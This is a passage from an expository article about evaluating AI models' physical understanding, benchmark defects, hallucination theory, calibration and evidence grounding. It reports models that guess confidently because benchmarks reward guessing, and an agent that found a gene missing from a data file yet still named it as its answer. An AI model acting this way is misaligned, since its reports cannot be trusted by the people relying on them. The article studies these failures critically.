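Vafa and colleagues then applied what they call an inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow many. The probe tests how a model generalises and, despite its name, doesn't read internal states. A student who knows Newton's laws will use masses, distances and speeds to generalise from a few measurements, and a model that has learned those laws should do the same.

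The idea is easiest to see in Othello, where two different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. Researchers give each board a label of 0 or 1 at random, train a copy of the model on 100 labelled examples, and see what labels it gives to other sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. If the model generalises from the board, it should give the same label to sequences that end in the same board, and it should often give different labels to sequences that end in different ones. In symbols:

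$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x_i)=\hat m_D(x_j)\,\big|\,\phi(x_i)=\phi(x_j)\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-P\big(\hat m_D(x_i)=\hat m_D(x_j)\,\big|\,\phi(x_i)\neq\phi(x_j)\big)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* and *x<sub>j</sub>* are two sequences, *φ* gives the true state of the board, and *m̂<sub>D</sub>* is the copy after training on the set of labels *D*. A model that gives everything the same label scores perfectly on R-IB but fails D-IB, so both measures are needed. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

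A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on Othello scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB, while the same network without any Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. After training, its top prediction was a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time, but it had not learned to generalise from the board. It was worst at telling apart boards that allowed the same legal moves. Training did help on a separate task, judging which colour had more discs, where it raised accuracy from 75 to 96 per cent.

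For orbits, the labels are numbers, so Vafa and colleagues compared the model's generalisations with those of an "oracle", a program that receives the true masses, positions and velocities. They trained 100 copies of the orbit model on 100 small datasets. The copies often made similar predictions for planets in very different states, and different predictions for planets in nearly the same state.

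They also asked for the force directly. Newton's law is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the planet and its star, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. Vafa and colleagues trained the model further on the true forces for one per cent of the observations from our own solar system, and its other force predictions were poor. They then used about 10,000 solar systems and ran a symbolic regression on the results, which is a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five random samples and got five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m*<sub>1</sub>)), in which the distance does not appear at all. The oracle's predictions led to Newton's law every time.

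Three general-purpose language models from mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did badly in a smaller test. Each received a planet's path with ten force values and had to fill in 440 more, without being told that the numbers were forces. The test used only five solar systems and models that have since been replaced, so it is weak evidence about current models. The orbit experiment doesn't depend on using the latest model, because it shows that a model can predict almost perfectly and still yield a useless force law.

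### How accurate predictions can coexist with a wrong law

A lone planet's next position can be calculated in more than one way. Newton's way needs only its last two positions and the pull of the star. If the time step Δ*t* is short,

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t-\mathbf{r}_{t-1}-GM\,\frac{\mathbf{r}_t}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}\,(\Delta t)^2$$

where **r** is the planet's position measured from the star and *M* is the star's mass. The first two terms carry the planet on in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the star. Kepler's way is to fit an ellipse to the earlier positions and continue along it:

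$$r=\frac{a(1-e^2)}{1+e\cos\theta}$$

Here *a* sets the size of the ellipse, *e* sets its elongation, and *θ* is the planet's angle from its closest point to the star. The timing comes from Kepler's rule that planets speed up as they approach the star, and no step of the calculation uses force.

Newton's method and the ellipse put the planet in the same place, so a model that only has to predict the paths of lone planets gains nothing from learning about force. A test can tell the two methods apart only in a situation where their predictions differ. If a second star passes by, the old ellipse no longer describes the planet's path, but Newton's method works with one more term added. Vafa and colleagues included no such case in their training data, and even left out the planets' pull on one another because it was so small.

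In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated what such models learn instead. They first looked at how Vafa and colleagues' model represented position. The model had started with a random vector for each of its 7,000 position bins, so neighbouring bins were no more alike than distant ones. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, but a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. It is hard to get an accurate distance from positions this imprecise, let alone an inverse-square force.

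Liu and colleagues then trained their own models on simpler orbits, using ordinary numbers instead of bins and adding some noise to the inputs to make the models more robust. These models predicted well, but Newton's law still didn't emerge. When a model was given 100 earlier positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only two, probes recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the dimensions less well.

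The models that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between these models by accuracy would therefore have picked a Keplerian model over a Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the Newtonian models would cope with truly unfamiliar situations.

Internò and colleagues make a more serious objection to the orbit experiment. To test the model, Vafa and colleagues had to train it further, and this may have destroyed the structure they were looking for. When Internò and colleagues repeated the experiment, the extra training made the model discard quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on ones that stay constant, such as mass. Linear probes recovered the inverse-square pattern from frozen models, whose weights were left unchanged. Internò and colleagues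 report correlations above 0.90 for these models and about 0.05 in cases where further training had wiped out the structure.

Three of Vafa and colleagues' five formulas contain masses but no distance, which fits this explanation quite well. Further training can also cause the opposite error, making a network seem to have learned more than it has. Internò and colleagues found that it produced good energy estimates from a network that had never learned to predict a simulated supernova explosion properly.

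Still, the objection does not support the stronger claim that the orbit model had discovered Newton's law. Frozen probes show that the ingredients of the law were present, but they can't show that the model used them to predict orbits. The test by Vafa and colleagues matters in practice because scientists often adapt a general model to a new task with a small dataset. In their experiment, the adapted model did not retain whatever it had learned about gravity.

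### Scoring answers to physics problems

Most users only ask a model questions, without seeing its internal states or retraining it, so it is natural to judge it by its answers. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) survey a large body of research on how models fail at reasoning. They distinguish reasoning that depends on physical interaction, such as predicting how objects will move while handling them, from reasoning that does not. They also separate plain failures from unstable successes, where a model answers correctly until someone rewords the question. They attribute the failures partly to language models learning passively from text, whereas people develop basic mental skills by acting in the world.

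The survey is useful as a catalogue of things to test, but much of its evidence comes from older models such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-mini. A collection of failures also doesn't show how often current models fail, because it leaves out the cases they get right.

Much newer evidence on written physics problems comes from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a preprint led from Yale University. It examined six benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with reference answers). Leading models had scored surprisingly badly on several of them, which did not match physicists' experience of using the models. The team had experts sort the supposed errors into three groups: the model was wrong, the grader had rejected a correct answer, or the question or its reference answer was defective.

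Some of the defects were elementary. One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight *P*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered *P*/(3√6) and got no credit because the reference answer was written as √6*P*/18, which is the same value. Another reference answer, about the apparent angles between stars, was wrong because of an arithmetic error in its last line.

The changes in GPT-5.6 Sol's average score were large:

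| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Average score before and after | What the experts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | Removed 13 defective questions |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | Removed 26 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | Removed 18 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | Removed 86 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | Repaired 29, removed 1 |
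| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | Reviewed 56, repaired 19, removed 2 |

The scores are averages over four attempts at each question, except the earlier CritPt score, which averages five. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics had relied on rule-based graders that often rejected correct answers written in a different form, so part of the rise in their scores comes from a more flexible grader. The grader for CMT-Benchmark did not change.

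*Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, published in The News, reports that physicists checked 250 answers marked wrong and found only 12 real physics errors. That result is in the preprint, but it covers four of the six benchmarks. Of the other 238 cases, 143 were defective questions or reference answers and 95 were grading mistakes. Across all six benchmarks, there were 19 model errors in 308 cases, but grading mistakes were not counted for two of the benchmarks.

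Neither figure is the model's error rate. The reviewers of HLE-Physics and PHYBench saw only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, with up to five attempts per question. This selection favoured broken questions, because a good model will be marked wrong every time if the reference answer is wrong, but will often answer a sound, difficult question correctly at least once. With the 86 defective questions removed from HLE-Physics, the model still failed about one attempt in five.

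Removing questions can also raise a score by itself. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6 Sol got the equivalent of about 96 questions right per attempt before the review and about 91 after it, so the higher percentage came from a shorter test. That is fair if the removed questions were defective, and Ansari and colleagues say the model had often solved them correctly. But two reviewers looked at 84 of the rejected HLE-Physics questions and initially disagreed about 24. In 13 of those cases, one blamed the question and the other blamed the model. A third review settled the disagreements. The reviewers, who were physics PhD students, also saw a preliminary review written by an AI system, which may have influenced them.

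The evidence from CritPt is stronger in some ways. More than 50 physicists wrote its problems to resemble small research projects, and Epoch AI reports an average of over 40 hours of expert review for each one. Even so, the Yale team found defects in 21 of the 56 problems it examined. The team had no access to the official answers, so its experts worked out their own. Each problem had one reviewer, who could use AI tools. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6 per cent on the 56 before the team repaired any questions, so most of the rise came from the new answers and grading. If the model had failed every attempt at the 16 problems outside the final set, it would still have scored 67.5 per cent on all 70, assuming the experts' answers are right.

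The News compared the old CritPt score of about 32 per cent with a new one of 94.4 per cent. The new score counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, so the average of 87.5 per cent is more relevant to a user who asks once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commissioned its own corrections to CritPt and reported a similar average of 88.4 per cent for a different model. This provides some corroboration, although Anthropic developed that model.

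The remaining errors are more instructive than the scores. In one problem, a projectile explodes in flight and the model must work out where the fragments land. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol used the correct principle that the fragments' centre of mass continues along the original path, but did not check whether it applied to the landing places. The fragments can reach the ground at different times, so their landing places do not give the centre of mass at any one moment.

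This evidence strongly suggests that the best current models can solve advanced physics problems. It does not show how they solve them, and the questions in three of the benchmarks came from public sources that may have been in the training text. Ansari and colleagues also caution against assuming that success on set problems carries over to research. They gave AI agents several open questions in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any. The forum post *ai is bad at physics* describes a preprint from Peking University in which agents could explain the methods of experimental papers but never reproduced a paper's full numerical results, because small mistakes in data analysis and simulation made the final numbers wrong.

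### Images and video

The Yale results apply only to text questions. Ansari and colleagues left out every question that needed a picture, including 549 of the 1,401 in PRISM-Physics, so the scores don't measure whether a model can read the angle of a ramp from a diagram.

Video generators seem to offer a more direct test, since they have to show how things move. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that larger models such as Sora produce better video, but that researchers still dispute whether this reflects physical understanding or better pattern matching. It adds that most world models trained without labelled data learn which events occur together but not which events cause others.

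Video has the same problem as the orbits. A model could produce a convincing clip of a glass falling off a table by using something like a law of motion or by drawing on thousands of similar clips. Asking for the same fall on the Moon would be more informative, if someone measured how long it took. The glass should take about two and a half times as long to reach the floor as on Earth, and a viewer who judged only whether the clip looked natural might prefer one with the wrong timing.

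### A solved problem and an actual object

One PRISM-Physics question is about an Olympic diver who drops from a ten-metre board and enters the water at 14 metres per second. The task is to find the depth at which drag has slowed her to a tenth of that speed, given a drag constant of 0.4 per metre. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 5.76 metres (the natural logarithm of 10, divided by 0.4), but the automatic grader marked it wrong.

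The question gave the model all the information it needed. For a real diver, somebody would have to find the drag constant, which depends on her body and posture and can't be worked out from physics alone. The depth would be 7.7 metres if the constant were 0.3, but 4.6 metres if it were 0.5.

Newton's law likewise predicts a planet's next position only from its current one, and even an astronomer who understands gravity perfectly needs a telescope to find a new comet. A world model, however good, describes how one state leads to the next, so the present state of a particular object has to come from observation or from the testimony of someone who observed it.

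A good model can at least detect when this information is missing. Another PRISM-Physics question required calculating how long an electron took to reach a detector, but gave neither its speed nor the distance. GPT-5.6 Sol answered that the time could not be determined. The benchmark counted this as an error because the reference answer was 33 nanoseconds, but a user should want the answer the model gave. Someone then has to supply the missing measurements, or connect the model to an instrument that can take them.

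## Estimating how often a confident claim is false

GPT-5.6 Sol could decline the question about the electron because the question omitted the speed and the distance. Missing information is harder to notice when the question is complete but the model has not learned the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

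Theory explains why such hallucinations occur and which facts they affect most, but only testing shows how often they occur. The measured rates depend heavily on what each test counts.

### Why accurate text still leads to false statements

A model can learn a falsehood from a misprint, but removing every error from its training text would not prevent all false claims. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for arbitrary facts, which a learner cannot work out from any rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the novel *The Shining*, which came out in 1977. A model cannot work out that year from a rule, so it has to have read it. The boiling point of water on a mountain is a systematic fact, because it follows from the air pressure. The half hour that Saussure's water took to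 boil is closer to arbitrary, because it depended on his stove and pot.

The proof uses a method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good for estimating how much one has not yet seen. If a botanist picks 100 plants at random on a hillside and 20 of them belong to species that she has picked only once, the chance that her next plant belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the claims in a training text occur only once, about 20 per cent of the claims in further text from the same source will be new to the model. A model that predicts text well must therefore assign about that much probability to new claims. It can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false claims.

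In Kalai and Vempala's simplest version, the following holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} \;-\; \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *M̂F* is the share of claims that appear exactly once in the training text, and *n* is the number of training documents. Miscalibration is the gap between the probabilities the model gives to claims and how often those claims occur in the source of its training text. The theorem assumes that the documents are independent samples from a fixed source, that each contains at most one claim, and that none of the claims is false. It also assumes that falsehoods greatly outnumber facts, that all unseen claims are equally likely to be true to someone who has read only the training text, and that the model generates text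 without a prompt.

The facts mentioned only once matter because their number indicates how many other facts the text left out. The model may remember the once-mentioned facts themselves perfectly well.

The bound also suggests where hallucination is avoidable. Most scientific articles appear in several indexes and reference lists, so Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical need for a model to invent references, although early chatbots were known for doing so. Shao's *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025) cites a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6 per cent of its references on scientific topics with a broad consensus. This result fits the theory, but Shao calls such evidence "episodic".

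### Writing a true statement and recognising one

Kalai and colleagues later extended the argument to models that receive prompts and can reply "I don't know". They compared writing with an easier task, which is to look at a statement and judge whether it is valid. Half of the statements in this task are true ones from the source of the training text, and half are random errors. Any language model can do the task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Without prompts, the result is

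$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

where *err* is the share of the model's output that is false, *err*<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of statements it misjudges in the "is it valid?" task, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, is a weak measure of miscalibration. To calculate it, one takes the statements that the model accepts as valid and compares how much probability the model gives them with how much of the source text they make up. The theorem assumes error-free training text and a finite set of plausible statements, but it applies to any kind of model.

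An invented example shows how the terms fit together. A hundred mountain huts each have a warden, and the source text mentions every warden's birthday equally often. Pairing each warden with each day of the year gives 36,500 possible statements, of which 100 are valid and 36,400 are errors. The model's training sample includes 80 of the birthdays. The model gives each of those 80 statements a probability of 1 per cent and spreads the remaining 20 per cent evenly over every day for the other 20 wardens, or 1/36,500 per statement.

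The threshold for counting as valid is 1/36,400, so the model accepts the 80 birthdays it has seen and rejects everything else, including 20 of the 100 true statements. True statements make up half of the task, so it misjudges 10 per cent overall. It gives the 80 accepted statements a total probability of 80 per cent, which is also their share of the source text, so *δ* is zero. The bound is then 2 × 0.10 − 100/36,400, or 19.7 per cent. In practice, 20 per cent of the model's output is about the wardens whose birthdays it hasn't seen. It gets those dates right once in 365 times, so 19.9 per cent of its statements are false.

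Training tends to keep *δ* small. If scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down would lower the loss, further training will move the model in that direction.

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues also derive a bound from the singleton rate *sr*, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

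Here |*E<sub>c</sub>*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c* (364 for a birthday) and *N* is the number of training examples. They summarise the formula by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of them. That is roughly right only for very large *N*. With *δ* at zero and a singleton rate of 20 per cent, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 18 per cent for a hundred million examples, 7.7 per cent for a million, and no positive minimum for ten thousand.

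Formulas such as Kalai and Vempala's bound cannot be used to calculate a real model's error rate. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) treated the bound as an equation and found that the weights of its terms varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they studied only the direction of the effects.

### What the theorems leave out

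The model in the example could avoid all its errors by replying "I don't know" about the 20 wardens. This is consistent with the theorem, because "I don't know" never appears in the source text. The model now puts 20 per cent of its probability on that reply, which raises *δ* to 0.2 and takes the bound below zero. The theorem therefore implies that a model cannot both imitate its text closely and make no errors. Pretraining favours imitation, but developers can change that afterwards.

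Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have had only pretraining. As a counterexample to the claim that all language models must hallucinate, they describe a program that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but few people would find it useful. A model can also avoid some errors by looking up a fact, or by reading a thermometer instead of predicting the temperature. The theorems apply when a system has to answer from its training alone.

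They also leave out some causes of error. Real training text contains falsehoods, which lead to more errors. A model may also be bad at a task even when a rule settles the answer. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

Kalai and Vempala also define truth in an unusual way. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, their framework counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the distribution that the training documents come from. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if someone could confirm it with a thermometer. The later theorem avoids this by allowing any set of statements to count as errors, but a tester applying it to the physical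 world still has to find out which statements are false.

### Why a guess can earn a better score

Post-training teaches models to abstain to some extent, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score.

They propose telling the model that an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, while abstaining still scores zero. If the model is right with probability *c*, the expected score for answering is

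$$c-(1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero exactly when *c*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *c*)*t*, which simplifies to *c* > *t*. So answering pays only if the model's confidence exceeds *t*. For a model that is 60 per cent sure, the choice looks like this:

| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
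| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at *t* = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

The right threshold depends on how serious an error would be for the user. A guess made with 60 per cent confidence is good enough for a cook who asks how long to boil beans, because she can taste one and put the pot back on, but not for an engineer who asks how much weight a lift can carry.

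Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the version published in Nature) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered nearly all of them and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, a measure that gives no credit for abstaining. When the questions stated how errors would count, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two.

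They also tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. All four made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell, so a developer who ranks versions by accuracy would reject the improvement.

This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the hallucination in today's products it causes. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary *Why language models hallucinate* that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Measuring their influence would require comparing two copies of a model that differ only in how developers scored them during post-training.

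### Measuring calibration on ten claims

Abstaining at the right moments requires some measure of how likely an answer is to be right. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements turn out true. Of the claims that a calibrated system makes with 90 per cent confidence, about 90 per cent are true. Here are ten invented responses from a system that states its confidence:

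| Claim | Stated confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Water boils at about 85 °C on the summit of Mont Blanc | 90% | Yes |
| Ice floats on liquid water | 90% | Yes |
| Lead melts at a lower temperature than iron | 90% | Yes |
| At sea level, ethanol boils at a higher temperature than water | 90% | No |
| Sound travels faster in air than in water | 90% | No |
| Mercury freezes at about −39 °C | 60% | Yes |
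| Salt lowers the freezing point of water | 60% | Yes |
| Diamond conducts heat better than copper | 60% | Yes |
| Copper is denser than silver | 60% | No |
| Helium is lighter than hydrogen | 60% | No |

To measure calibration, we group the claims by confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share of its claims that are true. Three of the five claims at 90 per cent are true, a gap of 30 points. The claims at 60 per cent are true just as often, three out of five, so that group has no gap. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the claims gives an expected calibration error of 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.15.

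Ten claims are too few to judge a real system. Even a perfectly calibrated system that made five claims at 90 per cent confidence would get three or fewer right about 8 per cent of the time. A system can also be well calibrated without being useful. If this one had given 60 per cent confidence for every claim, its calibration error on these ten would have been zero, but its confidence would not have helped anyone tell the true claims from the false ones.

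Post-training can damage calibration. In curves OpenAI published in 2023, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a model is easier to calibrate when it chooses among four given answers than when it writes freely. In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which shares its title with the preprint, Vempala blames post-training that scores "I don't know" the same as an error, though he describes the underlying work as "entirely theoretical".

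When the Nature paper says well-behaved models "should be poorly calibrated", it is referring to *δ*, which measures the fit between a model's output and its source text. That fit gets worse when a model learns to say "I don't know" more often than people write it. Users care whether the system is right as often as its stated confidence implies, and this can improve even as the fit to the source text gets worse. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing it by giving a model the same questions with different confidence thresholds and checking whether it abstains on the right ones.

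### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

One of the largest independent tests is AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. It has 6,000 expert-level questions on business, law, health, software, the humanities, and science and engineering, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*. On the test's main index, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when its answer is more than 50 per cent likely to be right.

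Artificial Analysis (2025) defines its "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by the sum of wrong answers and abstentions. Because the rate leaves out correct answers, it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. According to CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* (2026), a secondary compilation, GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86 per cent in May 2026. It got 57 per cent of the questions right and had an index of 20, which implies that it got about 37 per cent wrong and declined only about 6 per cent.

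The same arithmetic works for other models, and it reproduces the rates that CodingFleet lists for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is some reassurance about a weak source:

| Model and date | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort), May 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, May 2026 | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 29% |
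| Claude Opus 4.7 (maximum effort), May 2026 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort), September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 26% |

The figures are rounded. Those for Claude Opus 4.7 come from its index and its listed hallucination rate, because the compilation gives its accuracy only roughly. Those for Claude Fable 5.1 come from its accuracy of 67 per cent and its index of 43, which Artificial Analysis reported after the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

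Which model hallucinates least depends on the measure. Claude Opus 4.7 has the lowest hallucination rate of the four. Claude Fable 5.1's rate is twice as high, but the answers it gives are slightly more likely to be right. It knows the answers to more questions, which leaves fewer to guess at, though it guesses at most of those. GPT-6 Astra led the index with 44 at its high setting. It ranked below the third most accurate entry, which scored 65 per cent, so it got at most about 21 per cent of the questions wrong.

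The highest index score rose from 33 to 44 in a few months, mainly because newer models answer more questions correctly. The share they answer wrongly has fallen little, if at all. Artificial Analysis has revised the test, so comparisons over time are rough. On hard questions like these, a confident answer from a leading model was still false about a quarter of the time.

MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the later results page, at 1 per cent. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score zero, so a low rate on this measure does not show that a model knows much.

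*PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about things that do not exist. Six open models invented an answer 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what a made-up term meant, but only 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether the thing existed. Overall rates ranged from 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3. The models that declined to answer most often also tended to decline questions about real things, so some of their apparent caution was indiscriminate. These models are fairly old and mostly small, but the gap between the two wordings suggests that a simple precaution is to ask whether a thing exists before asking about it.

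An average of 86, 33.4 and 0.6 per cent would be meaningless because each is a share of something different: questions that GPT-5.5 failed to answer correctly, questions about things that don't exist, and references on well-settled topics. Tests also differ in whether models may search the web, how long they may reason, whether the instructions invite them to abstain, and how answers are graded. According to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a grader that requires an exact match can reject a correct answer because its list of accepted names is incomplete. The defective physics benchmarks described above had the same fault.

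Someone who needs an error rate for her own work can therefore learn more by testing the model on a sample of her own questions whose answers she can check. The sample has to be fairly large. If a model answers 100 such questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be 3 per cent, since a model with that rate would answer all 100 correctly about one time in twenty.

### Errors at the edge of knowledge

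A test like that needs known answers, and scientists do much of their work on questions nobody has answered yet. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, argues that hallucinations are most dangerous there. Hardly anyone can spot an error in the predicted shape of an unstudied protein, whereas a sixth finger in a generated picture of a hand is obvious. The researchers who would most like a prediction are also the least able to judge it. Shao adds that AI tools often give an answer even where the science is unsettled.

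Rathkopf also gives reasons to expect such errors from scientific models. A protein of 100 amino acids has about 10<sup>130</sup> possible sequences, so even a very large training set covers almost none of them, and a model has to fill in the rest. Models also tend to get local detail right more easily than the overall structure. A predicted protein may consist of chemically sensible pieces and still have an unstable overall shape.

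One proposed remedy is to discard any output that lies far from the training data. In experiments with artificial data, this removed 95 per cent of the hallucinations. Rathkopf objects that in science it would also remove the discoveries, because a new kind of structure lies far from the training data too. Kalai and Vempala's framework has the same difficulty, because it counts a true statement from outside the source text as a hallucination.

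His own answer starts with a narrower definition. A hallucination is "corrosive" if it would change a scientist's conclusions, did not come from a deliberate simplification, and occurs under conditions that nobody knows how to predict. Errors are much less harmful when researchers know where they are likely, because researchers can then treat those predictions with caution, even without knowing which ones are wrong.

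His main example is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules. Its developers acknowledged that it can generate plausible structure in regions that have none. It therefore gives each part of a prediction a confidence score, which it learned to assign by training on structures that laboratories had already determined. Parts with low scores often appear as loose, noodle-like strands, so biologists can see not to read much into them. Rathkopf reports that predictions with high scores have agreed well with later experiments. He thinks this makes the system reliable enough to use, even though nobody can fully explain how it reaches its predictions.

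A model that is wrong about a protein may also be wrong about its own confidence. Rathkopf grants that this worry is reasonable, but replies that the confidence scores only have to track accuracy across many cases. His reply is convincing for proteins similar to ones that laboratories have checked. For a protein unlike any of those, it assumes that the scores will keep tracking accuracy as they have before, and Rathkopf himself calls this kind of reasoning precarious when a model has no other support. He therefore also relies on theory from outside the model. AlphaFold's developers used physical knowledge to design and train it, and the laboratory structures it learned from came from careful measurement and theory.

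His other case is GenCast, a weather model from the same company. It learned from a historical record that combines observations with physical simulation, and it matches or beats a leading conventional forecasting system on several standard measures. Forecasters can also compare each forecast with the weather that follows, so they can find out within days if a model's confidence has stopped matching its accuracy.

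Rathkopf's answer is therefore strongest where new measurements keep arriving, and it only partly applies to chatbots. Asking a model the same question several times, as in the SimpleQA experiment, gives a crude confidence score, which works when the model's errors vary between attempts. It fails when the model has learned a common misconception, because the model then repeats the same wrong answer. If a chemist asks for the melting point of an alloy that nobody has made, five matching answers may only mean that the model extrapolates the same way each time. She would have more reason to trust the figure if the model had correctly predicted the melting points of other new alloys before anyone measured them, but to be sure of this one she has to make the alloy and melt it.

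## Checking whether an answer follows the evidence supplied

An AI agent was asked which of four genes was the marker for endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. It searched a file of measurements for PECAM1, reported that the gene was not there, and then gave PECAM1 as its answer. The agent received full marks because PECAM1 was the answer in the benchmark's key.

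In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) deleted the gene from the file to see what would happen. The agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, called PECAM1 "the only option left". A measurement can improve an answer only if it is used, and a benchmark that checks only final answers can't detect whether the answer depends on the measurement.

### Editing the data behind a question

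Telling a model that the barometer reads 70.1 kilopascals instead of 57.8 is an easy test of evidence grounding, because the answer depends on that one number. Zhang and Li applied the same idea to single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in each of many cells. An agent has to write and run code to get an answer from these data.

They first fixed a reference statistic, a calculation that determines the answer from the file alone. For each of the four genes in the tendon question, the statistic is the gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells. The data support the gene with the largest difference, which in the original file is PECAM1.

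They then made three edited versions of the file:

| Version | Edit | Answer the data now support | Response that follows the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved | Shuffle the order of cells and genes, and rename the donors | PECAM1 | Give the same answer |
| Withdrawn | Delete PECAM1 | None | Change the answer, or state that the data do not settle it |
| Reversed | Swap the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell | PAX7 | Answer PAX7 |

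Next, they recomputed the statistic on every version to check that each edit had worked. They checked the raw counts as well as the processed values, because an agent that found an unedited copy could give the old answer and still be following the evidence.

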